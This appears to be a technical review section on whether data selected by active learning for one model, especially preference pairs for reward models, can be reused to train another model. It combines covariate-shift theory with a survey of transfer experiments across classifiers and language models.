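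## Learning theory: why data chosen for one model may not suit another

The main argument for training a new model on selected pairs does not involve weights at all. Collectors choose a pair by its prompt and responses, before anyone has labelled it. Their choice affects which pairs the dataset contains, but not how people judge them. If 70% of annotators prefer response A in some pair, 70% still prefer it after a selector has picked that pair out. Statisticians call this situation covariate shift: the training inputs differ from those the model will meet later, while the chance of each label given the input stays the same. (Collectors who discard pairs after seeing the labels, for instance because annotators disagreed, break this condition.)

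### When unweighted training works

Under covariate shift, a reward model that can represent the true preference probabilities will learn them from unweighted data. Tian (2024) proves this in a few lines in *Lecture 3* by considering one pair at a time. On any pair, predicting something other than the true probability raises the expected log loss by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is never negative. The true probabilities are therefore the best prediction on every pair, and so also on average over any mixture of pairs. A dataset full of near-ties leads to the same answer as a random one if it is large and covers enough of the space to rule out other answers.

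Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, first showed that when the model is correctly specified, meaning that it can represent the truth, the ordinary unweighted fit is more precise in large samples than any weighted fit. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extended the result to finite samples and proved that no method can improve on the unweighted fit by more than a constant factor. Logistic regression is one of their examples, and a Bradley-Terry reward model with a linear score is a logistic regression on the difference between two responses' features. If that reward model is correctly specified, fitting it with the weights that correct an accuracy estimate would only add noise.

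But reaching the right answer eventually is not enough for reuse, which also requires the consumer to match a random sample of equal size. The formula that Ge and colleagues derive for the excess loss helps with this comparison. With n labels, the loss is roughly proportional to

trace(I_pool × I_selected⁻¹) / n

where each I is a Fisher information matrix, which records how much an average label from that source narrows down each of the model's parameters. For a random sample the two matrices are equal, and the trace is simply the number of parameters. Selected data are better than random data when the trace is smaller than that.

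In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, hard pairs made up 20% of the pool and 71% of the labels. A consumer with two parameters, one for the score gap on easy pairs and one for the gap on hard pairs, has a trace of 0.8/0.286 + 0.2/0.714 = 3.1, compared with 2 for a random sample. It would need about 54% more labels to do as well. If the gap on easy pairs is already known and a consumer only has to learn the gap on hard pairs, the trace is 0.28, compared with 1 for a random sample, and each selected label is worth about 3.6 random ones. Both consumers would converge on the true gaps, but only the second should be trained on this dataset rather than on a random sample.

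These figures are for large samples. The proof by Ge and colleagues applies only above a certain number of labels, which in their logistic example grows with the fourth power of the number of features. Ignoring constant factors, ten features would require 10,000 labels. They acknowledge that the threshold may be higher than necessary, but the theory offers little reassurance about a large reward model trained on a few thousand pairs.

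### Preferences that one score per response cannot represent

Ge and colleagues suggest that large modern models are flexible enough to be approximately correctly specified. This is less convincing for reward models, because the Bradley-Terry formula gives each response a single score, no matter how large the network is. When annotators disagree, there may be no set of scores that reproduces their choices.

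Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table compares the annotators' preferences with the predictions of two reward models, each fitted to unlimited labels.

| | Annotators | Model fitted to all three pairs equally | Model fitted to A–B and A–C only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer A to B | 60% | 42% | 60% |
| Prefer A to C | 60% | 78% | 60% |
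| Prefer B to C | 100% | 82% | 50% |
| Order of scores | | B, A, C | A, then B and C tied |

The model fitted to all three pairs puts B first, although most people prefer A to B. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains why. With unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda score, the chance that a random annotator prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. Here B's score is 70% and A's is 60%. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) contains a similar theorem for annotators who differ in ways the data do not record.

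Since the Borda score depends on the alternatives, changing which pairs people compare, as small-margin selection does, can change the ranking that training aims for. Under the model fitted to all three pairs, B and C have the widest margin, so a selector using that model would leave them until last. If the budget ran out first, the consumer would learn the ranking in the final column and score B and C equally, although every annotator prefers B. More labels on the other two pairs would not help. Weighting would restore the ranking from the whole pool, as long as the B–C pair had some chance of selection. That ranking is not necessarily the right one, because it depends on the mixture of pairs somebody chose for the pool.

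DPO has a further problem if the policy cannot represent the true rewards. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO then finds the closest approximation it can, and that the number of labels on each pair determines what counts as close. In their example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the policy has one adjustable parameter. Raising the parameter makes the first response more likely and the second less likely. Even with unlimited labels that are perfectly consistent with the true rewards, DPO raises the parameter if nearly all of them compare the first response with the third, because the first usually wins. This makes the second response, the best of the three, less likely, and the policy's average reward falls below its starting value.

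With equal numbers of all three comparisons, the parameter moves the other way and the best response becomes more likely. The switch occurs when the comparison of the first and third responses is about 3.7 times as common as each of the others, a milder imbalance than the tenfold difference in selection probabilities in the earlier pool. The example proves that the failure is possible, but it provides little evidence of how often the failure happens, because a one-parameter policy is much simpler than a language model.

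Ge and colleagues also prove that when a model is misspecified, unweighted training can converge on the wrong answer, while weighted training converges on the best available one. Anyone reusing a dataset would therefore want to know whether the new model is correctly specified before deciding whether to weight the data, but they usually can't be sure.

### A group that never gets labelled

The argument for unweighted training also assumed that the labels cover the space. Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, give an example in which they do not. Points lie along a line in four groups, which hold 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the data. The learner chooses a threshold and classifies everything to the right of it as positive.

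| Group, from left to right | Share of the data | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| Far left | 45% | Negative |
| Centre left | 5% | Positive |
| Centre | 5% | Negative in its left half, positive in its right half |
| Far right | 45% | Positive |

The best threshold lies just to the left of the centre-left group. It misclassifies only the negative half of the centre group, for an error of 2.5%.

The learner starts with a few random labels, which will often all come from the two large groups, and places its threshold between those groups, in the centre group. It then repeatedly requests the label of the point nearest the threshold and refits. Every request falls in the centre group, and the threshold settles where the labels there change from negative to positive. The learner confidently classifies the whole centre-left group as negative and never requests a label from it. Its error is 5%, twice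 the minimum, and would stay there even with infinitely many labels. This can easily happen, since ten random initial labels would miss the centre-left group 60% of the time.

In preference data, the group that small-margin selection overlooks would be pairs that the selector ranks wrongly by a wide margin, such as those where it scores a fluent false answer far above a plain correct one. A more flexible consumer could in principle classify all four groups on the line correctly, but it would need labels from each group. A random sample of 100 would include about five from the centre-left group, whereas the selected data would include none.

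In *Two faces of active learning*, Dasgupta describes a remedy that keeps track of every threshold the labels have not yet ruled out and requests a label wherever any of these thresholds disagree. When the first labels come from the two large groups, every threshold between them is still possible, so the method requests labels in the centre-left group. Ensemble disagreement is a rough approximation that takes less computation, because it compares a handful of models instead of all the possible ones.

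Even the full remedy works only for models of the same type as the selector. When all the remaining thresholds give a point the same label, the learner infers that label without requesting the true one, which a different type of model might need. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* lists this as a drawback of such methods, since people who later switch to another type of model may not be able to reuse the data freely.

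Dasgupta and Hsu's solution is to divide the data into clusters, sample at random within each, and move on from a cluster once its labels are nearly all the same. They then give every point in the cluster the majority label, which produces a fully labeled dataset for any type of model. This works well when the points in each cluster nearly all share a label, but it would suit preference pairs poorly because two annotators often disagree about the same pair.

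### The claim that weighted samples are reusable

Importance-weighted active learning seemed to solve the problem, because its error estimates are unbiased for any type of model. Van Tulder and Loog's *On the reusability of samples in active learning* mentions slides by John Langford and colleagues that list reusability among the method's "fringe benefits".

Beygelzimer and colleagues proved an error bound that applies to any finite set of models, including sets the selector did not use. A consumer that minimises the weighted loss will therefore approach the best model it can represent, provided no selection probability falls below some minimum p_min.

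However, the guarantee allows selected data to do much worse than the same amount of randomly sampled data. In the worst case, learning from selected data can take up to 2/p_min² times as many labels as ordinary supervised learning, which is 800 times as many when p_min is 0.05. The actual number should be far lower.

One of the selection rules that Beygelzimer and colleagues analyse sets no minimum probability of labelling an example. The probability equals the largest difference in loss between any two models the selector is still considering, so it is zero when they all agree. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that the selector still finds a nearly optimal model of its own type. The proof does not extend to a consumer of another type, which may need labels for the examples on which the selector's candidates agreed.

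### Correct proportions, but fewer examples

Van Tulder and Loog's main objection applies even if every probability is positive and every weight is correct. Weights restore each region's share of the total, but they do not add examples. In the pool of 1,000 pairs, the 40 labelled easy pairs each have a weight of 20, so together they represent all 800 easy pairs. A consumer that still has something to learn about easy pairs must learn it from those 40, whereas a random sample of 140 pairs would have contained about 112 easy ones.

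They conclude that no selection can be reusable by every model. With a fixed budget, adding labels in one region leaves fewer for others, and for any region, some model needs those labels. Reuse can still succeed when the selector and consumer need similar examples, or when the consumer gains more in one region than it loses in another. The problem also shrinks as the dataset grows, because even neglected regions accumulate labels.

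Van Tulder and Loog then ask which pairs of models could be guaranteed to avoid the problem. They describe each model by its hypothesis space, the set of all the functions it could learn. For a reward model, this is every way of scoring responses that some setting of its parameters would produce. They argue that a guarantee has two necessary conditions:

- The selector can represent every function that the consumer can.
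- The consumer can represent the selector's best function.

The requirement that the selector can represent everything the consumer can is usually not met when the consumer is a larger successor. Suppose the selector is a small reward model that cannot detect a subtle reasoning error, while the larger consumer can. Data selection was not aimed at examples that show when this ability matters, so the consumer may not learn to use it. The consumer can also go wrong even if the small model's best function is the right one, because the larger model has many additional functions to choose from and the data may not contain the examples needed to reject the bad ones.

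Reusing data for a smaller model can violate the other requirement. If the consumer cannot represent the selector's best function, it must be fitted with an inferior one. The selected data contain enough evidence to show that the functions available to the consumer are inferior, but may not contain enough to identify the best of them.

The conditions are very restrictive, because the selector must be at least as flexible as the consumer without gaining anything from the extra flexibility. They are also not sufficient for small samples, where Van Tulder and Loog can guarantee reuse only if the consumer can also represent every function the selector reaches on the way to its best one. In that case, the two models are almost the same. One step in their derivation is doubtful, because it treats the weighted training error of a fitted model as an unbiased estimate of its true error. The conclusion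 holds without this step, because if the consumer can represent the selector's fitted function, and can represent no function that the selector cannot, both will choose the same function from the same data.

The guarantee also assumes that active learning works for the selector itself, which may not be true. In the example with four groups on a line, the selector and consumer are the same model, so both conditions hold, but the selected data are still worse than a large random sample.

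### Experiments with one selector and several consumers

Van Tulder and Loog demonstrated the problem with a dataset that has two large clusters in the middle of a line and a small cluster at each end containing 1% of the data. The labels alternate between positive and negative from one cluster to the next. The selector was a linear classifier, which can draw only one boundary. Its best boundary is in the middle, which misclassifies the small clusters. The consumer was a support vector machine with a radial-basis kernel, which is flexible enough to label all four clusters correctly. As expected, the selector mostly selected points near the middle, and the consumer did worse on the selected data than on random data. The difference was greatest for small samples.

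A second artificial dataset shows how large weights can do harm. It has two dense clusters surrounded by a sparse ring of outliers, and each outlier has the opposite label to its nearest cluster. The consumer was quadratic discriminant analysis, which fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class. With 10,000 unlabelled examples available, its error was 0.0208 when trained on the selected data and 0.0163 when trained on random data. The gap was wider with 1,000 available, at 0.0373 against 0.0234, but there was essentially no difference with 10 or 50. In many runs, a single heavily weighted outlier distorted the fit. The researchers had to tune the density of the ring to get this result, and they describe the effect as "quite hard to trigger". It did not appear when linear discriminant analysis or a linear support vector machine was trained on the same data.

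They also tested four existing datasets of 1,728 to 20,722 examples each. A linear classifier again selected the examples, and six types of consumer trained on them: linear regression, linear and quadratic discriminant analysis, and support vector machines with linear, polynomial and radial-basis kernels. They compared random sampling, plain uncertainty sampling, and importance-weighted selection with and without its weights, averaging over 100 random splits of the data.

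The results were mixed. On Ibn Sina, a dataset of Arabic handwriting, the polynomial support vector machine did better with importance-weighted selection than with random data, and the radial-basis one did about equally well with either. Both can draw curved boundaries that the linear selector cannot, so they don't meet the requirement about hypothesis spaces, but reuse still worked. Uncertainty sampling did much worse than random sampling on both Ibn Sina and a dataset of mushrooms. On the mushroom dataset, importance-weighted selection roughly matched random sampling, and Van Tulder and Loog suspect that uncertainty sampling had missed whole clusters.

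On the *alex* dataset, which comes from a simulated model of lung cancer, importance-weighted selection did worse than the alternatives for some consumers, and removing the weights improved the results. This happened in quite a few cases, most often with the two kinds of discriminant analysis. Van Tulder and Loog suggest that large weights made training unstable. But removing the weights does not always help, since on Ibn Sina reuse succeeded only with them. Both outcomes fit the theory of covariate shift, in which weights add noise when the model can represent the truth but correct an error when it cannot, though the experiments did not test this explanation.

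The evidence against relying on reuse is fairly good, because the failures were hard to predict from the type of consumer. It is less useful for estimating how often reuse fails, because the selector was linear in every experiment, two of the datasets were designed to cause trouble, and no dataset contained human preferences.

### What shared pretraining might change

Van Tulder and Loog show in theory that reuse can't be guaranteed to work on every possible problem, but it could still work on most of the problems people actually have. They suggest looking for conditions that make reuse likely, and expect that this would require strong assumptions about the data.

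Shared pretraining might supply such an assumption for language models, though the argument here is inferred from the theory. Reward models usually start from networks that have already learned from large, overlapping collections of text. Two large networks can both represent a very wide range of functions, so comparing their hypothesis spaces does little to predict what they will learn from 10,000 pairs. Their starting points probably matter more. If both already rank the easy pairs correctly and the same pairs are hard for both, they resemble the consumer in the earlier calculation that had only one parameter left to learn, for which a selected label was worth 3.6 random ones.

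The same reasoning suggests that reuse would fail on pairs that the selector ranks wrongly with confidence. A better successor differs from the selector partly on these pairs, and small-margin selection leaves them out. Models with similar pretraining may also differ in which pairs are hard for them, as the strong reward models in *Less is More* did.

Some indirect evidence suggests that it matters little which model selects the data. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) reports that changing the size and family of the reward models used to choose training data had little effect on the results, although a model with 3 billion parameters made somewhat better selections than one with 1 billion. But the reward models chose subsets of an existing preference dataset, so the experiments do not show how a new model would fare if the labels it needed had never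 been collected.

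## Transfer experiments with classifiers

The theory does not establish how often reuse fails on ordinary problems. Researchers have mostly studied this with classifiers, models that sort texts or records into categories, because labelled classification datasets are plentiful and the experiments require few resources.

Most of the experiments simulate active learning on a dataset that already has labels. The researchers set part of it aside for testing, hide the labels on the rest, and reveal them as the selector picks examples. They then train the consumer on the selected examples, on a random sample of the same size and, usually, on examples it selected itself, and compare the resulting accuracies. They repeat this with different starting samples and average the results.

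Suppose a consumer reaches 80% accuracy when trained on random data, 84% on data it selected itself and 82% on data another model selected. The other model's selections give it only half the gain from active learning, but they are still reusable for training because they beat random data. Some papers report the loss relative to the consumer's own selections and others report the gain over random data, so papers with similar results can reach opposite conclusions.

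### Intuitive rules that failed

Early results conflicted. Hu, Mac Namee and Delany (2015), in *Active Learning for Text Classification with Reusability*, recount that Lewis and Catlett successfully used a fast probabilistic classifier to select examples for a slower decision tree in 1994. In 2004, Baldridge and Osborne found that reused data did worse than randomly selected data for choosing between grammatical analyses of a sentence.

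In *Inspecting Sample Reusability for Active Learning*, Tomanek and Morik (2011) ran a much broader test. They used five datasets of 1,728 to 12,960 records and four types of classifier: naive Bayes, logistic regression, decision trees and linear support vector machines (SVMs). Each type selected data for each of the others, which gave 60 pairings. They added 40 pairings from named entity recognition, which means marking the names of people, organisations or genes in text. Most of the selectors chose examples with a small gap in probability between the two most probable labels, while the decision trees chose examples on which a committee of three disagreed.

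They scored each pairing with a formula they called REU:

REU = (other − random) / (own − random) − 1

"Other", "random" and "own" are the consumer's accuracy when trained on another model's selections, on random data and on its own selections, each averaged over a range of budgets. The invented consumer above would score (82 − 80) / (84 − 80) − 1 = −0.5. A score of 0 means that the other model's selections were as good as the consumer's own, and a score below −1 means that they were worse than random data.

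Reuse was common, though Tomanek and Morik had expected it to be rare. Only 15 of the 60 pairings on the record datasets scored −1 or lower, and 8 of those came from a single dataset. In entity recognition, 4 of 40 pairings scored that low, all with naive Bayes as the consumer on a collection about genes.

They also tested the rule that a model is always its own best selector. The rule held in 86 of 100 pairings, but not always: it failed in 8 of the 60 and 6 of the 40. Particular pairs of classifiers did not reliably work well together either. Naive Bayes was an excellent selector for logistic regression on three datasets, scoring about −0.1, but it scored −0.90 on a fourth and −2.04 on a fifth.

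The most surprising result was that reuse worked no better when the selector and consumer were uncertain about the same examples. Tomanek and Morik measured how closely each pair of models agreed in ranking examples by uncertainty, and this agreement had either no correlation with REU or a negative one. They also pointed out that swapping the selector and consumer leaves agreement unchanged but can change how well reuse works. On the gene collection, logistic regression selected well for an SVM (−0.08), but the SVM selected less well for logistic regression (−0.22). However, the correlations with REU are imprecise because each dataset had only 12 pairings.

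REU scores are unreliable when active learning barely helps the consumer. If the consumer's own selections give accuracy half a point above random data and another model's give accuracy one point below it, REU is −3, although the loss is small. Hu and colleagues used average accuracy instead, partly because REU assumes that a consumer's own selections are the best possible and random data the worst.

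### When the same model is the safer choice

Hu and colleagues studied seven datasets of 1,000 to 2,000 documents. Each dataset had two categories, such as spam and ordinary email. They used naive Bayes, a linear SVM and k-nearest neighbours, which labels a document based on the five most similar labelled ones. Each selector chose up to 500 documents.

The rule that a consumer should select its own data did much better here. It gave the best result for naive Bayes and the SVM on all seven datasets, and for k-nearest neighbours on three. By a count from the published results, 21 of the 42 pairings of different models did worse than random sampling. Nearest neighbours was the selector or the consumer in 18 of these. Only 3 of the 14 pairings between naive Bayes and the SVM did worse than random.

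Hu and colleagues suggest that nearest neighbours benefits from different examples than a linear SVM does because it classifies each document using the labelled documents closest to it. A linear SVM fits one boundary to the whole dataset, so a few documents near the boundary can be very informative. Nearest neighbours needs labelled documents in every region where it will make predictions. This resembles the theoretical objection that selection leaves too few examples in some regions to train a different type of model.

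Hu and colleagues recommend an SVM as the selector when collectors don't know which model will use their data. Their ranking includes the cases in which the SVM selected data for itself, but the SVM still ranks first without them. Its selections beat random data in only 9 of 14 pairings with other models, compared with 6 of 14 for each of the other two selectors.

Someone who inherits a dataset can choose only which model to train on it, because the selector is already fixed. The best model was often of a different type from the selector. On posts about two computer windowing systems, for example, naive Bayes did better than an SVM when both were trained on data the SVM had selected, because naive Bayes was the stronger classifier for that task. It would have done better still on data it had selected itself. A new model can therefore outperform the selector on a reused dataset even when the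 selection has put it at a disadvantage, so an improvement over the selector doesn't show that reuse did no harm.

### Neural networks and short texts

Lowell and colleagues added neural networks to these comparisons. They used an SVM, a convolutional network (CNN), which detects short patterns of words, and an LSTM, which reads a sentence word by word. The four datasets contained sentences from film reviews, subjective and objective statements about films, questions sorted by subject (TREC), and product reviews. They ran each experiment ten times.

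The table gives the LSTM's accuracy after entropy selection had labelled 20% of the pool, or about 600 to 1,700 texts.

| Dataset | Random data | Selected by SVM | Selected by CNN | Selected by LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 67.2% | 65.1% | 65.8% | 67.0% |
| Subjectivity | 86.7% | 86.3% | 85.8% | 87.6% |
| TREC questions | 71.5% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 73.3% |
| Product reviews | 68.0% | 66.6% | 66.5% | 66.3% |

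Training the LSTM on data selected by another model beat training it on random data in only one of eight cases. The SVM and the CNN benefited more often, and across all three models, data selected by a different model beat random data in 10 of 24 cases. The differences ranged from 2.6 points worse to 1.9 points better than random data, averaging about 0.3 points worse.

The models that selected the data also gained little from active learning. At the same budget, models trained on their own selections beat those trained on random data in 10 of 12 cases, but by less than half a point on average, so there was little benefit to transfer to another model. Across all of Lowell and colleagues' selection methods, including committees and BALD, and both budgets, training on a model's own selections beat training on random data in 60.9% of cases, while training on another model's selections did so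 in 37.5%.

These percentages count any difference in the average, however small, so they exaggerate how clearly the methods won or lost. But even a negligible average loss means that collectors did the extra work of active learning for no average benefit. The results also depended on details that few people would think to record. Lowell and colleagues at first failed to match an earlier study's results, and traced much of the discrepancy to a different set of pretrained word vectors.

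Reuse worked much better for entity recognition. Lowell and colleagues exchanged data between an LSTM-based tagger and a conditional random field, an older statistical model that labels the words of a sentence jointly. When the data was selected by uncertainty sampling, the model receiving it did better than it did with random data in seven of eight comparisons and equally well in the other. On OntoNotes, a large collection of news, conversation and web text, the conditional random field scored 77.6 with random data, 78.7 with the LSTM tagger's selections and 79.1 with its own.

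Tomanek and Morik had also found that entity recognition was the easier case for reuse. A likely reason is that most words are not names, so a tagger learns very little from many of the labels in random sentences. Any reasonable selector can find sentences with unfamiliar names, which help every tagger. Reuse would be more likely to work for preference data if the data also contained many trivial pairs that any selector could avoid.

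### Small selectors for large consumers

Some researchers select data with a small model and then train a larger one on it, because repeated retraining and scoring are slow with a large model. This direction of reuse matters most for preference data, since later models are usually larger.

Coleman, Yeh and colleagues (2019) had good results with images in *Selection via Proxy*. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, they trained a 164-layer network on data selected by a 20-layer version with about a sixth as many parameters. With half the pool labelled, the large network had an error rate of 5.4% when trained on the small network's selections, 5.3% when trained on its own, and 7.5% when trained on random data.

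They also found an explanation in the uncertainty rankings. Networks of different depths ranked images about as similarly as two separately trained copies of the same network did. Some of the mismatch between a selector and a consumer is therefore ordinary variation between training runs, which would remain even if the collectors never changed models.

Selecting data with a model less similar to the one being trained was riskier. Coleman and colleagues used fastText, a very simple text classifier, to select Amazon reviews for training a 29-layer network to tell positive reviews from negative ones.

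| Share of the pool labelled | Error on random data | Error on fastText's selections | Error on the network's own selections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.5% | 6.9% | 5.8% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 5.2% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 4.7% | 4.3% | 4.2% |

The failure at the 10% budget involved 360,000 labelled reviews, so even a large dataset may not be reusable. However, the result at that budget varied a lot between the three runs, and larger budgets produced a clear gain instead of a loss.

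Pretrained language models gave more mixed results. *Active Learning for Sequence Tagging with Deep Pre-trained Models* (2021) reported that entity recognition got worse when BERT and ELECTRA, two pretrained models of about the same size, were trained on data selected by each other. Performance dropped only slightly when BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT, were trained on each other's selections.

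Tsvigun, Shelmanov and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Computationally Feasible Deep Active Learning*, confirmed the pattern on two entity recognition datasets and two text classification datasets. BERT did about as well on DistilBERT's selections as on its own, but ELECTRA did noticeably worse on them than on its own. ELECTRA still did worse when the full BERT selected the data, so DistilBERT's small size was not the cause. After the models were trained on 1% of a news dataset, their uncertainty scores were usually most similar between a model and its distilled version. The losses from reuse are relative to the consumer's own selections, so they are compatible with Lowell and colleagues' finding that reused data for entity recognition still beat random data.

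Tsvigun and colleagues also proposed a repair, in which machine-made labels fill the gaps that selection leaves:

1. DistilBERT selects examples, and people label them.
2. The researchers train BERT on those labels and use it to label the rest of the pool.
3. They discard machine labels that look wrong, choosing how many to discard from BERT's error rate on held-out data.
4. They train the new consumer on the human and machine labels together.

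Consumers trained this way usually performed about as well as they did on data they had selected themselves, or slightly better. In one experiment, ELECTRA performed no worse on data selected by another model, even though it was a better model than the BERT that produced the machine labels. The method worked less well when DistilBERT or ELECTRA produced the labels. Tsvigun and colleagues also warn that it can make performance worse if the labelling model is much weaker than the consumer and the filter is too lenient.

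The equivalent for preference data would be to train a reward model from the selector's family on the selected pairs and use it to label the rest. This could help a new model learn easy preferences that the selection left out. However, the reward model would mislabel pairs that its family confidently ranks wrongly, and a filter based on the same family's uncertainty would probably keep those errors. Collectors would also have to publish the unlabelled pool alongside the labels.

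### Diversity and the order of selection

In *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers*, Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023) tested BERT, ELECTRA and RoBERTa (a version of BERT trained on more text), which all have 12 layers and 110 to 125 million parameters. The four datasets were Subjectivity and TREC, which Lowell and colleagues had also used, AG News (news articles sorted by topic) and CoLA (sentences labelled as grammatical or not). They added 50 labels at a time, up to 1,500, and repeated each experiment with 20 different starting samples.

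They compared entropy selection with two other methods. Core-set picks texts that cover the model's internal representation of the pool, regardless of uncertainty. BADGE selects for both uncertainty and variety. For each unlabelled text, it treats the model's most probable label as correct and computes the gradient, which is the change that training on this label would make to the model's last layer. Uncertain texts tend to produce large gradients. BADGE then draws a batch of texts whose gradients are large and different from one another, to avoid collecting many labels that would change the model in the same way.

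For a reward model with a linear score, this gradient is (1 − p) times the difference between the two responses' features, where p is the predicted probability of the favoured response. Near-copies of one confusing pair would have nearly identical gradients, so BADGE would rarely put several of them in one batch. Melo and colleagues tried to avoid such repetition with a bonus for unfamiliar prompts.

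Four datasets, three methods and six ordered pairs of different models gave 72 transfer settings. For each setting, Jelenić and colleagues compared the consumer's average score over the whole run with the average it got using random data. The table shows how many settings were significantly better, not clearly different, and significantly worse.

| Selection method | Same model, whole run | Different model, whole run | Different model, after the first 500 labels |
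|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 7 / 4 / 1 | 10 / 3 / 11 | 19 / 2 / 3 |
| Core-set | 7 / 4 / 1 | 10 / 10 / 4 | 16 / 6 / 2 |
| BADGE | 11 / 1 / 0 | 20 / 2 / 2 | 21 / 3 / 0 |
| Total | 25 / 9 / 2 | 40 / 15 / 17 | 56 / 11 / 5 |

Entropy selection did worse than random data much more often when the model changed (11 of 24 settings) than when it stayed the same (1 of 12). BADGE did worse than random data in only 2 of 24 settings when the model changed. This is partly because BADGE is a better selection method even when the model stays the same, but its results also transferred much better to a new model.

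The dataset mattered too. All 18 transfers on Subjectivity succeeded, while 15 of the 17 failures came from AG News and TREC. ELECTRA was the consumer in 9 of the 17 failures, which fits the difficulty Tsvigun and colleagues had selecting data for it. On CoLA, entropy selection sometimes chose so many sentences from the rarer category that RoBERTa began to predict that category far too often, and its score collapsed until later batches restored the balance.

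To explain the differences, Jelenić and colleagues defined acquisition sequence mismatch, which measures how differently two models select from the same pool. They run active learning once with each model and compare the first batches, then the second batches, and so on. Within each pair of batches they match every text to a counterpart in the other batch, so that the total distance between counterparts is as small as possible:

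mismatch = average over steps of [average distance between matched texts]

The distance depends on the average of each text's word vectors, which come from neither model. Two models that select different questions with similar wording therefore have a low mismatch.

Higher mismatch went with worse transfer on every dataset, but the rank correlations were weak (−0.11 on Subjectivity, −0.19 on CoLA, −0.27 on AG News and −0.38 on TREC). Based on the squared correlations, mismatch accounts for between 1% and 14% of the variation in ranks. Some of this could arise because BADGE has a low mismatch and also selects better data in general.

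Tomanek and Morik had found a similar relationship with a different measure. They grouped examples into 20 clusters and compared how two models' selections were spread across them. The rank correlation between this similarity and REU was positive on all five record datasets, at 0.08 to 0.40. They concluded that similar selections do not explain reuse, while Jelenić and colleagues took correlations of about the same size as support for that explanation. Similar selections probably help a little, but most of the variation in REU comes from something else.

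A collector also can't use mismatch to predict whether a dataset will transfer, because computing mismatch requires running active learning with the consumer and paying for the labels the consumer would have chosen.

The order of selection helped more to explain why entropy improved later. Under entropy selection, different models chose quite different texts in the early batches, but their complete datasets were more alike than under the other two methods. Jelenić and colleagues suggest that entropy selection concentrates on one part of the decision boundary at a time, in an order that differs between models. BADGE samples along the whole boundary from the start. If they are right, a small dataset selected by entropy depends heavily on which parts of the boundary were sampled first.

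### Why the two main studies disagree

Lowell and colleagues warned that data selected for one model will often do worse than random data when used to train another. Jelenić and colleagues saw "no significant risk" in transfer between pretrained models, particularly with more data. Their conclusion understates the risk for small budgets, since transferred data did significantly worse than random data over the whole run in 17 of 72 settings.

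Lowell and colleagues counted a transfer as successful only if it improved on random data, while Jelenić and colleagues counted it as successful unless it was significantly worse. This difference explains only part of the gap between their results, because more than half of the transfers in the later study were significantly better than random data.

BADGE accounts for some of the remaining difference between the two studies. For entropy selection alone, 10 of 24 transfers did better than random data in each study. But the later study's figure covers the whole run, including the first few hundred labels. After those labels, 19 of its 24 entropy transfers did better, at budgets similar to those at which Lowell and colleagues found 10.

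The remaining difference probably comes mostly from pretraining. Both studies used the Subjectivity dataset, which allows a fairly direct comparison. With about 1,600 labels, entropy-selected data from another model helped in only 2 of 6 pairings of the SVM, CNN and LSTM. All 6 entropy transfers between the pretrained models succeeded. Lowell and colleagues' neural networks started with pretrained word vectors but had to learn everything else from the selected data. BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA shared an architecture and had already learned from large collections of text. This supports the theoretical argument that shared pretraining makes reuse safer, but the studies differ in too many other ways to prove it.

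### Recent work with large language models

Recent studies of large language models mostly concern a related problem, which is how to choose a subset for fine-tuning from training examples that already have responses. This requires no new labels, so a poor choice can be reversed. The studies still show whether examples selected using one model are suitable for fine-tuning another.

Transfer from small models to large ones often works. *TRIM* (2025) used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to select 5% of the training data for two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Averaged over three question-answering tests, Llama-3.1-8B scored 64.2% when trained on this data and 63.5% when trained on data selected using Llama-3.1-8B itself. The corresponding scores for Mistral-7B were 65.4% and 64.8%. However, *TRIM* selects examples whose attention patterns resemble those in the target task and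 does not use uncertainty. In *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), subsets that worked well for a 1.5-billion-parameter model also tended to work well for a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, with a rank correlation of 0.82 in a single check.

Reusing selected data is riskier when the new model comes from a different family. *InstructDiff* (2026), which selects data by differences in entropy, found that the selections of two models from the same family overlapped three to four times as much as those of models from different families. Data selected by a model from the same family also gave better results.

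*Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples* (2026) separates the choice of how much of each kind of data to include from the choice of individual examples. A selection made with a Qwen model gave Llama-3.2-3B no advantage over a stratified baseline (−0.030, p = 0.45). When the researchers kept the proportions from Qwen but scored the examples again with Llama, the advantage returned (+0.091, p = 0.0067). Each comparison rests on five runs. If the result holds more widely, the proportions of a selected dataset are easier to reuse than its examples, and developers of a new model would benefit from choosing the examples again within each category. With preference data, they could choose only from pairs that already have labels.

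### From short texts to preference pairs

The largest difference between these classification tasks and preference data is label noise. Most people would agree on whether a question asks about a person or a place, even when a classifier is uncertain, so one label is enough. When two responses are almost equally good, one label is often not enough to establish which is better.

Two datasets of Amazon reviews used by Coleman and colleagues suggest how much label noise could matter. Uncertainty selection clearly helped when the task was to tell positive reviews from negative ones, where error rates were around 5%. It made almost no difference in predicting the exact number of stars, where error rates were around 40%. With half the pool labelled, the large network had an error of 37.6% when trained on its own selections and 37.9% when trained on random data. The second task also has more categories,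 so noise may not be the only cause. But a reward model that correctly predicts 65% or 70% of human choices is closer to the second case, in which uncertainty selection had little benefit even when the same model selected the data and trained on it.

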